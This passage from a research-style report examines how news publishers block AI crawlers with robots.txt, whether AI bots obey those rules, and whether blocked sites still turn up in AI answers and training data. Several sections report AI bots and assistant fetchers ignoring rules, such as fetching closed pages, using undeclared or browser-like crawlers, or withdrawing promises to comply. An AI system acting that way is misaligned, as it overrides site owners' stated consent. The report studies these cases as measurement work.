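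It calls the split by function the market's "emerging default", based on the 23 of 70 publishers that fully block GPTBot but give OAI-SearchBot at least some access. Those 23 are only a third of the sample, but more than half of the 39 publishers that fully block GPTBot. The other 16 fully block both bots. FT Strategies, which advises publishers on this subject, warns that the split still leaves them exposed because licensing money is moving towards live retrieval.

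The two studies are fairly close on GPTBot and far apart on OAI-SearchBot. Three other counts include the same pair of bots.

| Count | Sites blocking GPTBot | Sites blocking OAI-SearchBot |
|---|---|---|
| BuzzStream | 62% | 49% |
| FT Strategies, full blocks only | 56% | 23% |
| Zyte, newspapers | 51% | 25% |
| IPTC | 38% | 20% |
| AnswerIndex, all kinds of site | 17% | 7% |

Partial blocks could in principle explain the whole gap between BuzzStream and FT Strategies. FT Strategies counts a bot as blocked only if the rule covers the entire site, and BuzzStream does not say how it treated narrower rules. If all 23 publishers in the split group had partial rules against OAI-SearchBot, counting those rules would raise FT Strategies' figure from 23% to 56%, above BuzzStream's. The Associated Press may be an example of this difference in counting. Tobitt lists it as blocking every bot, while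 FT Strategies records a full block on GPTBot but only a partial one on OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User.

Zyte's figures make this less likely to be the main reason. Zyte seems to count any "disallow" rule, even a narrow one, because it reports a wildcard rule on 86% of newspaper sites, though only 3% use one to block the whole site. Even so, it finds half as many sites refusing OAI-SearchBot as GPTBot. And 12% of newspapers expressly allow OAI-SearchBot, compared with 3% for GPTBot, so some publishers treat the two bots differently on purpose.

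The sample probably matters more. FT Strategies chose its publishers to show a range of practices, and it favoured those involved in public discussions about AI licensing or crawler access. Such publishers have more reason to set a separate policy for each bot. BuzzStream and Wrubel both chose sites by traffic, and their results show the same pattern. In Wrubel's count, 24 of the 29 American sites that block OpenAI's training bot also block its assistant bots, though he includes partial blocks, which may inflate that number.

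Timing could have widened the gap a little, but it is a weak explanation. The Wall Street Journal blocked OpenAI's bots in BuzzStream's data but allowed them by July 2026, when FT Strategies read the paper's file. However, Wrubel's count also dates from 2026, and it shows little difference between training and assistant bots.

BuzzStream's table shows a clearer split between the blocking of training bots and retrieval bots than its conclusion does. The table marks 21 of the 25 largest sites as blocking training bots. Only nine of those 21 have a "yes" for retrieval bots, while ten have "partial" and two have "no". The conclusion is based on the figure for sites that block at least one retrieval bot, which is probably inflated by the inclusion of Claude-Web.

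Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) used the same kind of measure on sites of all kinds in October 2026. Of the sites that block a training bot, 47% in Canada, 59% in Mexico and 64% in the US sample also block at least one of seven search bots. Grouping bots this way makes publishers look more uniform than comparing two bots from the same company does.

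Together, the counts favour FT Strategies' position on OpenAI's bots. Outside the lists of highest-traffic sites, publishers block OpenAI's search bot about half as often as its training bot. The difference is smaller among the highest-traffic sites in the UK and the US.

### How many bots a typical publisher refuses

A count of publishers that block "at least one" bot also leaves out how many each one blocks. About half of the IPTC's publishers block none of the 63 names, 24% block 21 or more, and only 7% block between one and five. Publishers that block any AI bots usually seem to block many of them.

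Even long block lists miss some of the bots that collect data for AI, whether for an AI company's own use or for sale to others. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* checks 1,000 leading publishers every day and reports that their rules cover, on average, 21% of the known bots of this kind. Known Agents' *Robots.txt Analysis for nzherald.co.nz* counts 62 such bots, so the average would be about 13. The New Zealand Herald's rules fully block 175 bots of various kinds but still miss six of the 62, which gives it a score of 90%.

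Known Agents sells tools for monitoring and controlling bots, and it presents low coverage as a problem to fix. But the score gives every bot equal weight, so a file that names only the dozen busiest bots could get a low score and still address most of the AI bots that visit the site.

An allowlist avoids this problem and covers future bots, but few publishers use one. Deck reported in November 2026 that about 2% of the 1,000 sites disallow all bots by default, including the technology news site The Register, and that many of the others in this group belong to News Corp.

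## Tests and server logs on whether AI bots obey

In controlled tests, the training bots of the largest AI companies mostly obeyed a robots.txt rule that closed a whole site. Bots that open a page because a user asked a question have been less consistent, and in December 2025 OpenAI stopped promising that its own, ChatGPT-User, will follow robots.txt. In publishers' server logs, a growing share of AI bot requests goes to pages that robots.txt tells them not to open, but part of that growth may come from how TollBit, the company behind the figures, calculates the share.

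Researchers can test a bot by writing a rule on a site they control and recording what the bot then requests. This gives clear results, but only for a few sites. Server logs cover far more traffic, but researchers must work out which rule applied to each request and who really sent it.

### A live site with four versions of the file

In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested four versions of the robots.txt file, each for two weeks, on a busy website run by their own institution (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The first version disallowed only a few addresses, the second requested a 30-second wait between pages, the third disallowed everything except one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. Eight bots, most of them from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions. Under each version, the site received more than 110,000 visits, and between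 75 and 87 known bots came.

They gave each bot a score between 0 and 1 for each rule. For the full ban, the score was the bot's requests for robots.txt divided by all its requests. A bot that requested only robots.txt scored 1, while one that fetched four pages each time it requested the file scored 0.2.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | All but one directory closed | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
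| AI training bots | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| AI search bots | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Headless browsers (browsers run by software) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average for all types, including non-AI bots | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages fit that conclusion, but the three scores measure slightly different things. A visitor that requested only one page automatically counted as respecting the delay, and many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was in place.

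The conclusion also doesn't hold for training bots and assistants, two of the three types of AI bot, which followed the full ban better than either of the milder rules. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User all scored 1, meaning they requested only robots.txt while the site was closed. PerplexityBot scored 0.20, so about 80% of its requests were for pages that robots.txt had closed. For Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, the score was 0.03 and the share about 97%.

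These scores come from one site, and they depend on the name each visitor gave. Anyone can send requests under another company's name, so some of the requests counted against PerplexityBot may not have come from Perplexity. A bot that checks robots.txt once a day would also have kept fetching pages for some hours after each change, although that should make little difference over two weeks.

### Tests on purpose-built sites

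For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built two small websites and used robots.txt to bar AI bots from both, one with a wildcard rule and the other by naming each bot. Nine AI bots visited between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven of them obeyed: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider read robots.txt and fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User came once without reading the file, although nobody had asked ChatGPT to visit, and the researchers could not explain the visit. PerplexityBot did not visit either site, so the test does not show whether it obeys.

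In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants to open pages on the sites. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both requested robots.txt and stopped after finding that it disallowed them.

The results were very different for apps in ChatGPT's store, where outside developers offer their own versions of the chatbot. Some of these apps fetch pages with crawlers that the developers or their suppliers run. Liu and colleagues found 23 such crawlers, of which 20 never requested robots.txt and only one read and obeyed it. A newspaper that names all of OpenAI's bots in its robots.txt file therefore does not stop most of these crawlers.

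Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found that ChatGPT-User disobeyed a robots.txt rule. On 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their own server, in a directory that robots.txt closed to ChatGPT-User. The bot requested robots.txt and, within the same second, fetched the page. OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that site owners could use robots.txt to keep this bot out.

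The tests would be consistent if ChatGPT-User obeyed a rule that closed a whole site but not one that closed only part of it. Liu and colleagues closed their whole sites, as Kim and colleagues did in their fourth version, and the bot stayed out when it had read the file. Cui and colleagues closed a single directory, and the bot entered it. When Kim and colleagues left one directory open, AI assistants as a group scored only 0.13. None of the papers set out to test this explanation, and the log that Cui and colleagues published shows a single visit. If the explanation is right, publishers that close only their archive or premium pages are less protected from this bot than those that close everything.

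### Why an answer does not prove a visit

Cui and colleagues also tried a less direct test in spring 2024. They picked five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes, and asked ChatGPT 20 questions about each site's current prices or rankings. It got between 36% and 60% right, depending on the site. They took this as evidence that the bot had accessed the sites, but ChatGPT could also have found the answers on other websites or in a search engine's copy of the pages.

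Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found that chatbots often get text through search engines' crawlers. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visiting bot different details, such as a different home town. When a chatbot later repeated a detail, they could tell which bot had collected it. Of the 18 chatbots that repeated any, ten gave details that only the crawlers of Google, Bing or the smaller search engine Brave had received. Claude repeated details shown to Brave's crawler, while Perplexity repeated details shown to PerplexityBot and to Googlebot.

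After two months, Seiden and colleagues used robots.txt to block all bots from ten of the sites and took the other ten offline. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later, finishing in April 2026. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups. The content from the offline sites must have come from stored copies, and the content from the blocked sites may have too, so the researchers do not treat the result as proof that any bot disobeyed robots.txt.

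The chatbots of Meta, Amazon and IBM look more suspicious. They returned text from the blocked sites but not from the offline ones, which could mean that they were fetching the blocked pages live. They might instead stop using a stored page once its site no longer responds. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Meta's and Amazon's bots obeyed.

It is unclear how long a chatbot can use a stored copy of a page. TollBit (2025) found that ChatGPT kept a page for 30 minutes, while Claude still had it when the test ended after 16 days. But Seiden and colleagues got details of a site from ChatGPT two weeks after the site had gone offline. The site had originally served those details to OAI-SearchBot, so they probably came from OpenAI's search index rather than a page ChatGPT had saved during an earlier conversation.

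If a publisher adds a rule and finds its articles in a chatbot's answers a week later, it therefore needs to check its server logs before accusing anyone of ignoring the rule.

### What TollBit's logs measure

TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots and a way to license their pages to AI companies, so it benefits if publishers decide that robots.txt does not work. But its logs cover far more traffic than any of the tests.

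The share of AI bot requests in those logs that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports more than 26 million such requests in March 2025 alone. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives a TollBit average of about 30% for the end of 2025, with ChatGPT-User as high as 42%.

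TollBit seems to count rule-breaking requests as a share of all AI bot requests, including those to sites that have no rule against the bot. If so, the share can rise without any bot changing its behaviour. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over 100 sites. If the number of sites that disallow it rises from 10 to 30, the share of its requests that break a rule rises from 10% to 30%. TollBit notes that more publishers were trying to block bots during this period.

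The mix of bots also changed. Bots that fetch pages for live answers made 49% more requests in the first quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, and they overtook training bots in TollBit's logs. If they follow robots.txt less often than training bots do, the overall share of requests that ignore it rises even if each bot behaves as before. The logs are therefore good evidence that AI bots request very large numbers of pages that robots.txt closes to them, but weaker evidence that the bots became nine times as likely to ignore it in a year.

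The figures may also be too low, because they cover only bots identifiable in server logs. TollBit warns that visits from newer AI browsers and agents can look just like human visits.

TollBit's figure of about 15% for the first half of 2026 does not show an improvement on the earlier 30%, because the two figures measure different things. Southern (2026) reported on the new data in August in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (PPC Land, 2026) describes the new figure as the share of identified page fetchers that reached pages European sites had disallowed. It leaves out training and search bots, covers only Europe and counts fetchers instead of requests.

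In the same data, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the AI search company You.com) each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. On the other sites, the bot may have obeyed, or it may have had no reason to open a closed page.

A bot can have few recorded violations because few sites disallow it, so a low count does not show that it obeys the rules. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so it has had few opportunities to violate a rule in Europe. PPC Land makes the same point about newer fetchers in general.

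### How often bots ask for robots.txt

ScalePost, which works with publishers on AI access to their content, found that robots.txt accounted for 0.15% of the requests from four AI companies, or about one request in 670. The robots.txt standard lets a crawler store the file and reuse it, normally for up to 24 hours, so the low share doesn't by itself show that bots disregard the file. A bot that fetches 670 pages a day from a large news site and checks the file once a day would produce ScalePost's figure while obeying every rule.

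The share of a bot's requests that go to robots.txt also depends heavily on how many sites allow the bot. On the site that Kim and colleagues closed completely, that share was 100% for GPTBot, because it obeyed robots.txt. The share would be close to zero on a site that allows GPTBot.

A bot that reads robots.txt may still disobey it. Bytespider read the file and kept crawling in the test by Liu and colleagues, as did ChatGPT-User in the test by Cui and colleagues.

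A bot that never requests robots.txt is harder to excuse. Kim and colleagues found that 15 of 47 bots never requested it during the two weeks when the whole site was closed. Some may have had a copy from elsewhere, but a copy from before the change would have been out of date.

### Whether a fetch for a user counts as a person's visit

OpenAI has withdrawn its promise that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt, arguing that a user starts the visit. This bears directly on BuzzStream's figure of 71% for retrieval bots.

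Perplexity already held the same position when Cui and colleagues did their research, and Google applied it to Google-Agent in March 2026. Anthropic still promises that Claude-User will respect robots.txt.

BuzzStream's retrieval group consists of four bots. OpenAI and Perplexity do not promise that ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User will obey rules against them, and Anthropic has retired Claude-Web. The fourth, OAI-SearchBot, is the only one still in use whose operator says it will obey, and 49% of the sites block it. The share of top news sites with a rule that should actually keep out one of these bots is therefore better put at 49% than at 71%.

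Some of the publishers in BuzzStream's count probably wrote their rules against ChatGPT-User while OpenAI still promised to follow them. OpenAI may now decline to follow those unchanged rules. A site that blocks both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User loses its place in ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT may still open its pages to answer a user's question.

The argument for OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT does the job of a web browser when someone asks it to open an article. A person requested the visit, and ordinary browsers do not check robots.txt before loading a page. Koster designed the file to stop automated visitors from overloading servers, and fetching one page to answer one question adds very little load. Liu and colleagues also note that the standard does not clearly cover this kind of visit.

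The argument against it is that the user often only types a question, and the assistant selects which sites to open and how many. TollBit says that AI tools often read more pages than a person would to answer the same question, and that the person may never see those pages. The publisher then pays to serve the article, but nobody sees its advertisements or subscription offer. TollBit has a stake in the argument because it wants publishers to charge for these visits, but its description of the problem is reasonable.

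The comparison with a browser seems fair when a user gives the assistant an address and asks what is on the page. It is much weaker when the assistant does the research itself and returns a finished answer. OpenAI's wording covers both cases. Assistants can also technically obey the file in either case. In November 2024, ChatGPT and Meta's assistant did so when they refused to open pages that the researchers had explicitly asked for.

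Some organisations no longer rely on bot operators to comply voluntarily. The advertising trade body IAB Australia concluded in July 2026 that robots.txt is not a reliable control for live agents, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare announced the same month that, from 15 September, it would by default block both training bots and user-triggered fetchers from pages with advertisements on sites newly joining its network.

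### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of using undeclared bots to reach sites that had refused its declared ones. It had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, closed them to all bots and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described their content in detail. Cloudflare said that in the same test ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

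Perplexity disputed how many of the requests were its own, saying that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from another company's service. It accepted that its assistant fetches pages when users ask for them, but argued that this is not crawling and that robots.txt does not apply. Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to pages.

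Cloudflare's design was stronger than most tests that rely on a chatbot's answers, because the sites were new and Perplexity should have had no older copies to use. The academic tests give mixed support. PerplexityBot's score of 0.20 in the study by Kim and colleagues counts against the company, and the argument about users' requests does not apply to PerplexityBot, which builds a search index. But Seiden and colleagues found that Perplexity still returned text from their blocked sites after one week but not after two, as one would expect if it had read the new rule and then dropped the pages.

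Sources disagree about what Perplexity had promised. Kim and colleagues list PerplexityBot among the bots whose operators say they will not respect robots.txt, but Cui and colleagues report that Perplexity promised it would. Kim and colleagues may have confused PerplexityBot with Perplexity-User.

### Results by type of bot

Most of the big companies' bots passed the tests, yet TollBit counted millions of requests for closed pages. Sorting the test results by type of bot removes much of this apparent conflict.

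| Type of bot | Obeyed in a test | Disobeyed in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Training bots | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot | Bytespider |
| Search bots | OAI-SearchBot, Applebot | PerplexityBot |
| Fetchers run by the AI company | ChatGPT-User (whole site closed), Meta's assistant | ChatGPT-User (one directory closed) |
| Fetchers run by other companies for ChatGPT apps | 1 of 23 | At least 20 of 23 |

The tests gave each bot one result, while TollBit's average gives more weight to bots that make more requests. The traffic TollBit measures has been shifting towards bots that fetch pages for live answers. The average also counts every request for a disallowed page, so it would include any visits in which ChatGPT-User ignored a rule for part of a site. TollBit's average could still reach 30% even if GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed every rule.

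Timing probably explains some of the rest. The tests by Kim, Liu and Cui and their colleagues were over by spring 2025, months before OpenAI withdrew its promise for ChatGPT-User. TollBit's 42% for that bot comes from the period when the policy changed. In a more recent experiment, Search Engine World gave twelve AI assistants private web addresses and checked the server logs. Its report, *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, calls the usual advice that reputable AI companies respect the file "mostly wrong". The experiment tested assistants, so it does not contradict the good results for training bots.

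A rule against GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot will therefore probably keep that bot off the site. A rule against OAI-SearchBot probably will too, although the evidence comes mainly from two small websites. Publishers cannot count on a rule against ChatGPT-User, and would have to check their own server logs to see whether it works.

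## Whether blocked sites still appear in AI answers

Whether a block keeps a site out of AI answers depends on the AI product. The New York Times and the BBC block AI bots, and in recent studies ChatGPT and Gemini almost never cited them, while AI Overviews and Perplexity often did. BuzzStream concluded in March 2026 that blocking makes little difference, but it did not compare sites that block with similar sites that don't.

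### BuzzStream's citation study

BuzzStream published this follow-up to its January figures on 19 March, according to PPC Land. Nero collected 4 million citations, the links that AI products give as sources, from 3,600 prompts in ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. He reported that among the top-50 news sites, 70.6% of those that block ChatGPT-User still appeared in the citations, as did 82.4% of those that block OAI-SearchBot and 88.2% of those that block GPTBot.

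A site counted as appearing in AI answers if it was cited even once. The data contain about 1,100 citations per prompt, so a site could lose 99% of its citations and still appear. A citation from any AI product also seems to count. Nero gives the example of CNBC, which blocks all three OpenAI bots and was cited 1,298 times, but he does not say how many of those citations came from ChatGPT. Most could have come from AI Overviews without any bot breaking CNBC's rules.

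The percentages may not mean what the article says. Its text gives 70.6% as the share of blocking sites that were cited, while its summary table gives it as the share of cited sites that block. The table's version fits the arithmetic better. On a list of up to 50 sites, each of the three percentages is possible only for a group of 17 or 34. Press Gazette reported from the January data that 26 of the 50 largest sites block ChatGPT-User, which matches neither group size. All three percentages would be correct if ChatGPT or the other products cited 17 news sites in total, and 12, 14 and 15 of those sites block the three bots. In that case, BuzzStream found that most cited news sites block OpenAI, but did not report how many blocking sites went uncited.

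Nero also reported that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that block its search bot or its user-triggered fetcher, and 95.4% from sites that block GPTBot. These percentages must cover only the news sites on BuzzStream's list, because the counts behind them imply a total of about 5,620 citations. They therefore don't support PPC Land's conclusion that most of what ChatGPT cites comes from sites that restrict AI.

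In the same table, Google-Extended has the same figures as GPTBot, 5,362 citations and 95.4%. That could happen if the same cited sites block both, but the row cannot describe Google's products, because Yahoo blocks Google-Extended and alone had almost 30,000 citations in the data. The row probably compares ChatGPT's citations with a rule that only Google reads.

The 70% figure would still be striking if BuzzStream had classified the sites correctly. BuzzStream gives no breakdown by site, so a few much-cited publishers could account for most of the 70%. Business Insider could be one of them. Wrubel's count and the January data disagree on whether it blocks OpenAI, and its owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

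### Comparing sites that block with sites that do not

cloro's *Do Sites That Block GPTBot Get Cited Less by ChatGPT?* (2026) makes the comparison that BuzzStream left out. cloro, which sells data on AI citations, checked 1,058 prominent websites of all kinds. It divided each site's citations over two days by the number of times the site appeared in Google's ordinary results, so that well-known sites would not automatically score higher. The table gives the median for each group.

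| Bot | ChatGPT, sites blocking the bot | ChatGPT, other sites | Perplexity, sites blocking the bot | Perplexity, other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.003 | 0.417 | 0.566 | 1.143 |
| OAI-SearchBot | 0 | 0.394 | 0.039 | 1.083 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.259 | 0.333 | 0 | 1.167 |
| Google-Extended | 0.308 | 0.348 | 0.273 | 1.162 |

cloro argues that a block mainly reduces citations in the product of the company whose bot it names. The ChatGPT figures fit that well. The Perplexity figures don't: sites that block Google-Extended, which has no bearing on Perplexity, have less than a quarter of the other sites' rate there. Many of them may block PerplexityBot too, or they may be the kinds of site that Perplexity rarely cites.

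The GPTBot result is also hard to attribute to the blocking rule, because OpenAI treats GPTBot and its search bot, OAI-SearchBot, separately. At most a quarter of the sites that block GPTBot in cloro's sample also block OAI-SearchBot, yet the typical GPTBot blocker gets almost no ChatGPT citations. Some of the citation gap between blockers and other sites therefore probably comes from other differences between them, and cloro says its data cannot prove causation.

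OpenAttribution's *LLM Citation Compliance Report* (2026) separates the two OpenAI bots more clearly. In May 2026 it collected answers to 330 prompts through AI companies' developer interfaces. Of OpenAI's 3,576 citations, 14.5% went to sites that block GPTBot but only 1.1% to sites that block OAI-SearchBot. Anthropic's figures were 14.4% for its training bot and 2.4% for its search bot. Few sites block search bots (3.4% of cloro's sample block OAI-SearchBot), so the 1.1% would probably be low even if OpenAI ignored those blocks. Still, the pattern matches OpenAI's stated policy.

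### The New York Times and the BBC

The clearest evidence comes from comparing how several AI products cite the same publisher. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) analysed 31 million citations that his company, Goodie, recorded in 11 AI products between October 2025 and July 2026. About 495,000 of those citations went to 37 major news sites. Goodie also classified the robots.txt files of 105 UK and US publishers by how they treat 25 AI bots.

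ElBermawy concludes that blocking works against companies that honour it but has no effect on Grok (the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI), AI Overviews or the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Those three account for about half of the news citations. His evidence on blocking mostly concerns the New York Times, which blocks all 13 major AI bots.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found a similar pattern for the BBC. In October and November 2025, it put 100 news queries to four AI tools and checked which outlets the tools cited.

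| AI product | Citations of the New York Times (Goodie) | Answers citing the BBC (IPPR) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini | 0 | 0% |
| Claude | 1 | not tested |
| AI Overviews | 8,007 | 52.5% |
| AI Mode | 2,527 | not tested |
| Perplexity | 4,303 | 36% |
| Grok | 37,642 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 4,214 | not tested |
| Meta AI | 1,755 | not tested |
| Copilot | 971 | not tested |

Chance cannot explain the zeros for the Times. By Goodie's percentages, ChatGPT made roughly 59,000 of the news citations, and the Times received about 12% of citations across all products. OpenAI might have its own reasons to leave out the Times, which sued it in 2023, but that would not explain the newspaper's absence from Gemini. Google's two products make the best comparison, because a rule against Google-Extended covers Gemini but not AI Overviews, and both publishers are missing from Gemini and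 common in AI Overviews.

"Does nothing" describes the other half of the result less accurately. The Times does not block Googlebot, which supplies AI Overviews, and ElBermawy notes that Grok has no published crawler for a site to name. The Times therefore had no working rule against either product. Google has since let site owners opt out of AI Overviews through Search Console. The Times does name Perplexity's bots in its rules, but Perplexity cited it anyway. ElBermawy is inconsistent about which three products lack a working opt-out, since his FAQ lists Perplexity instead of DeepSeek.

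Goodie sells software that tracks how often AI products mention a brand, so it benefits when publishers worry about their visibility. ElBermawy advises publishers to allow search and retrieval bots even if they block training bots. The IPPR doesn't sell such a product, but its test was small, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) also reports the IPPR's warning that the sources AI tools cite can change overnight.

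A larger academic test supports the finding on the BBC. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories in six languages. The models received each question on the day its story appeared. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

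GPT-5 still got 85% of the questions right and Claude 90%. With web search turned off, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, so the models were finding much of the same news on other sites. The questions were multiple-choice, and scores fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the models had to answer without a list of options. But these two models could still report the BBC's news without citing the BBC.

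### Citations before and after a block

No published study seems to have compared how often AI answers cited a news publisher before and after it began blocking AI bots. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied publishers that began blocking, but they measured visits rather than citations.

A publisher that compares only its own citations before and after blocking AI bots could easily misjudge the effect. seoClarity, a search marketing company, found that the average number of citations in a ChatGPT answer dropped steeply and then recovered in March and April 2026. A site that added a blocking rule just before the drop would have seen its citations fall even if the rule had no effect. A fair test would need a comparison with similar sites that didn't change their robots.txt files.

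The experiment by Seiden and colleagues comes closest to testing this, although it used invented websites. DuckDuckGo's chatbot, Duck.ai, returned details from the sites while they were open, stopped within a week of the block and resumed within a week of its removal. This is good evidence that blocking affected that one product. ChatGPT kept returning details for the full two weeks of the block, even though OpenAI says its search takes about 24 hours to adjust to a new robots.txt.

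This may be consistent with the zeros for the New York Times. OpenAI's bot may visit a small, unknown site too rarely to read a new rule within two weeks, but the Times is a large site that had blocked OpenAI for years. If so, a block works much better on pages published after the block than on pages already in an index.

### How a blocked site can still be cited

The best-documented way for blocked sites to reach AI answers is through search engines, whose crawlers few publishers can realistically block. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) pointed out that Copilot uses Bing's crawler, so a publisher that blocked Copilot through robots.txt would also drop out of Bing. Seiden and colleagues traced details in answers from Grok and the Chinese chatbots Qwen and Kimi to visits by Googlebot, a source that none of the companies behind these chatbots had disclosed. The visits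 came from Google's own network, so they were not made by another bot using Googlebot's name.

Nero suggests that some AI tools don't need the page itself because they work from the title, address and short extract in a list of search results. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* describes a more limited case, in which OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may show the link and title of a disallowed page if another search provider supplies the address. A publisher can prevent this with a "noindex" tag, but only if it allows the bot onto the page to read the tag. Researchers cannot tell from a count of links whether the chatbot used the full article or only showed a link of this kind.

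Blocked sites can also appear in AI answers through licensing deals, which let a publisher send its articles directly to an AI company. ElBermawy cites the Associated Press, which has a deal with OpenAI and, he says, blocks all of OpenAI's bots. In Goodie's data, 80% of the agency's citations come from ChatGPT. The deal could plausibly explain this, but FT Strategies found that the agency's robots.txt blocks OpenAI's search bot from only part of the site, so some of the citations could come from ordinary crawling. Deals also don't guarantee citations. Business Insider and Politico are both covered by their owner's deal with OpenAI, but Business Insider ranks third in Goodie's benchmark while Politico's share rounds to zero.

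Citations of copies on other sites are harder to count. The Tow Center found ChatGPT citing a USA Today article through a version on Yahoo News, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. A study that sorts citations by web address would count that one for Yahoo and not for USA Today. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found something similar with paywalls. When asked about 140 Canadian articles, four AI models covered the content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free ones (64% against 70%). In most cases the same story was freely available elsewhere.

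Some bots also ignore the rules or hide who they are. Seiden and colleagues found that six of the 18 chatbots, including Grok, repeated details shown only to visitors that looked like ordinary web browsers. A robots.txt rule cannot single out a bot that doesn't identify itself by name, which may partly explain why Grok cites the New York Times so often.

Perplexity's citations alone don't show how it got the pages. The company told Press Gazette that it respects robots.txt but also gets pages through outside crawlers, and that it had changed its agreements so that those crawlers respect the file too. OpenAttribution's figures from May 2026 are consistent with that account, since only 6 of Perplexity's 5,764 citations went to sites that block PerplexityBot. But OpenAttribution tested the developer version, which may behave differently from the public one. Goodie's total for the Times covers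 ten months without a monthly breakdown, so it can't show whether the citations stopped after Perplexity changed its agreements.

Archives such as Common Crawl could supply older articles, including some collected before a publisher blocked bots. They probably didn't supply answers to the BBC questions, which were about news published the same day. Nero doubted that old copies explained his results, because only 15% of the cited publications in his data existed before ChatGPT. But bots could also have copied pages after ChatGPT's launch, since many publishers didn't add their rules until long afterwards.

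## What blocking removes from the text that models learn from

In January 2025, about 8% of the text in one widely used English training collection came from sites that refused AI bots. Small models trained without that text did as well on general knowledge as models trained with it, and slightly worse on medicine. Reputable news sites refuse AI bots far more often than misinformation sites do, so blocking could make training text less reliable. There is little evidence that it has made any model's answers worse.

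### How much training text comes from sites that block

Developers take much of their training text from past crawls of the web, often Common Crawl's. They measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites whose text appears in three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived robots.txt files to calculate how much of each collection came from sites that had since barred AI bots.

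That share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the roughly 3,950 sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

All of this text is still in the collections. C4 dates from April 2019, four years before OpenAI told site owners how to refuse GPTBot. The figures show how much of the text a bot that follows sites' rules could not collect again. They overstate the loss to any single developer, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site's text as restricted if the site fully refused even one of several organisations. Among the largest sites in C4, those refusing OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 9.8% for Google's AI bot.

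Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2% to 4% of all the text would be restricted by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7% to 11%. In two later projects, the losses of English text fell within that range. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, and lost 8% of the tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, did the same to the training data for a family of Swiss models and lost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

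*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, gives a much higher figure. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages whose sites refused its bot access by August 2025. The sample included only the million most visited sites, which block more often than others. The researchers also checked the rule for each page, so they caught blocks that cover only part of a site.

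Counting sites instead of text gives far lower numbers. *Who sets the consent signal?* found in October 2026 that between 0.70% and 3.82% of sites in five European countries opt out of AI training. It also found that lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl leave out sites that have blocked its bot. Compared with a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, Common Crawl's list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

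### Reputable news sites and misinformation sites

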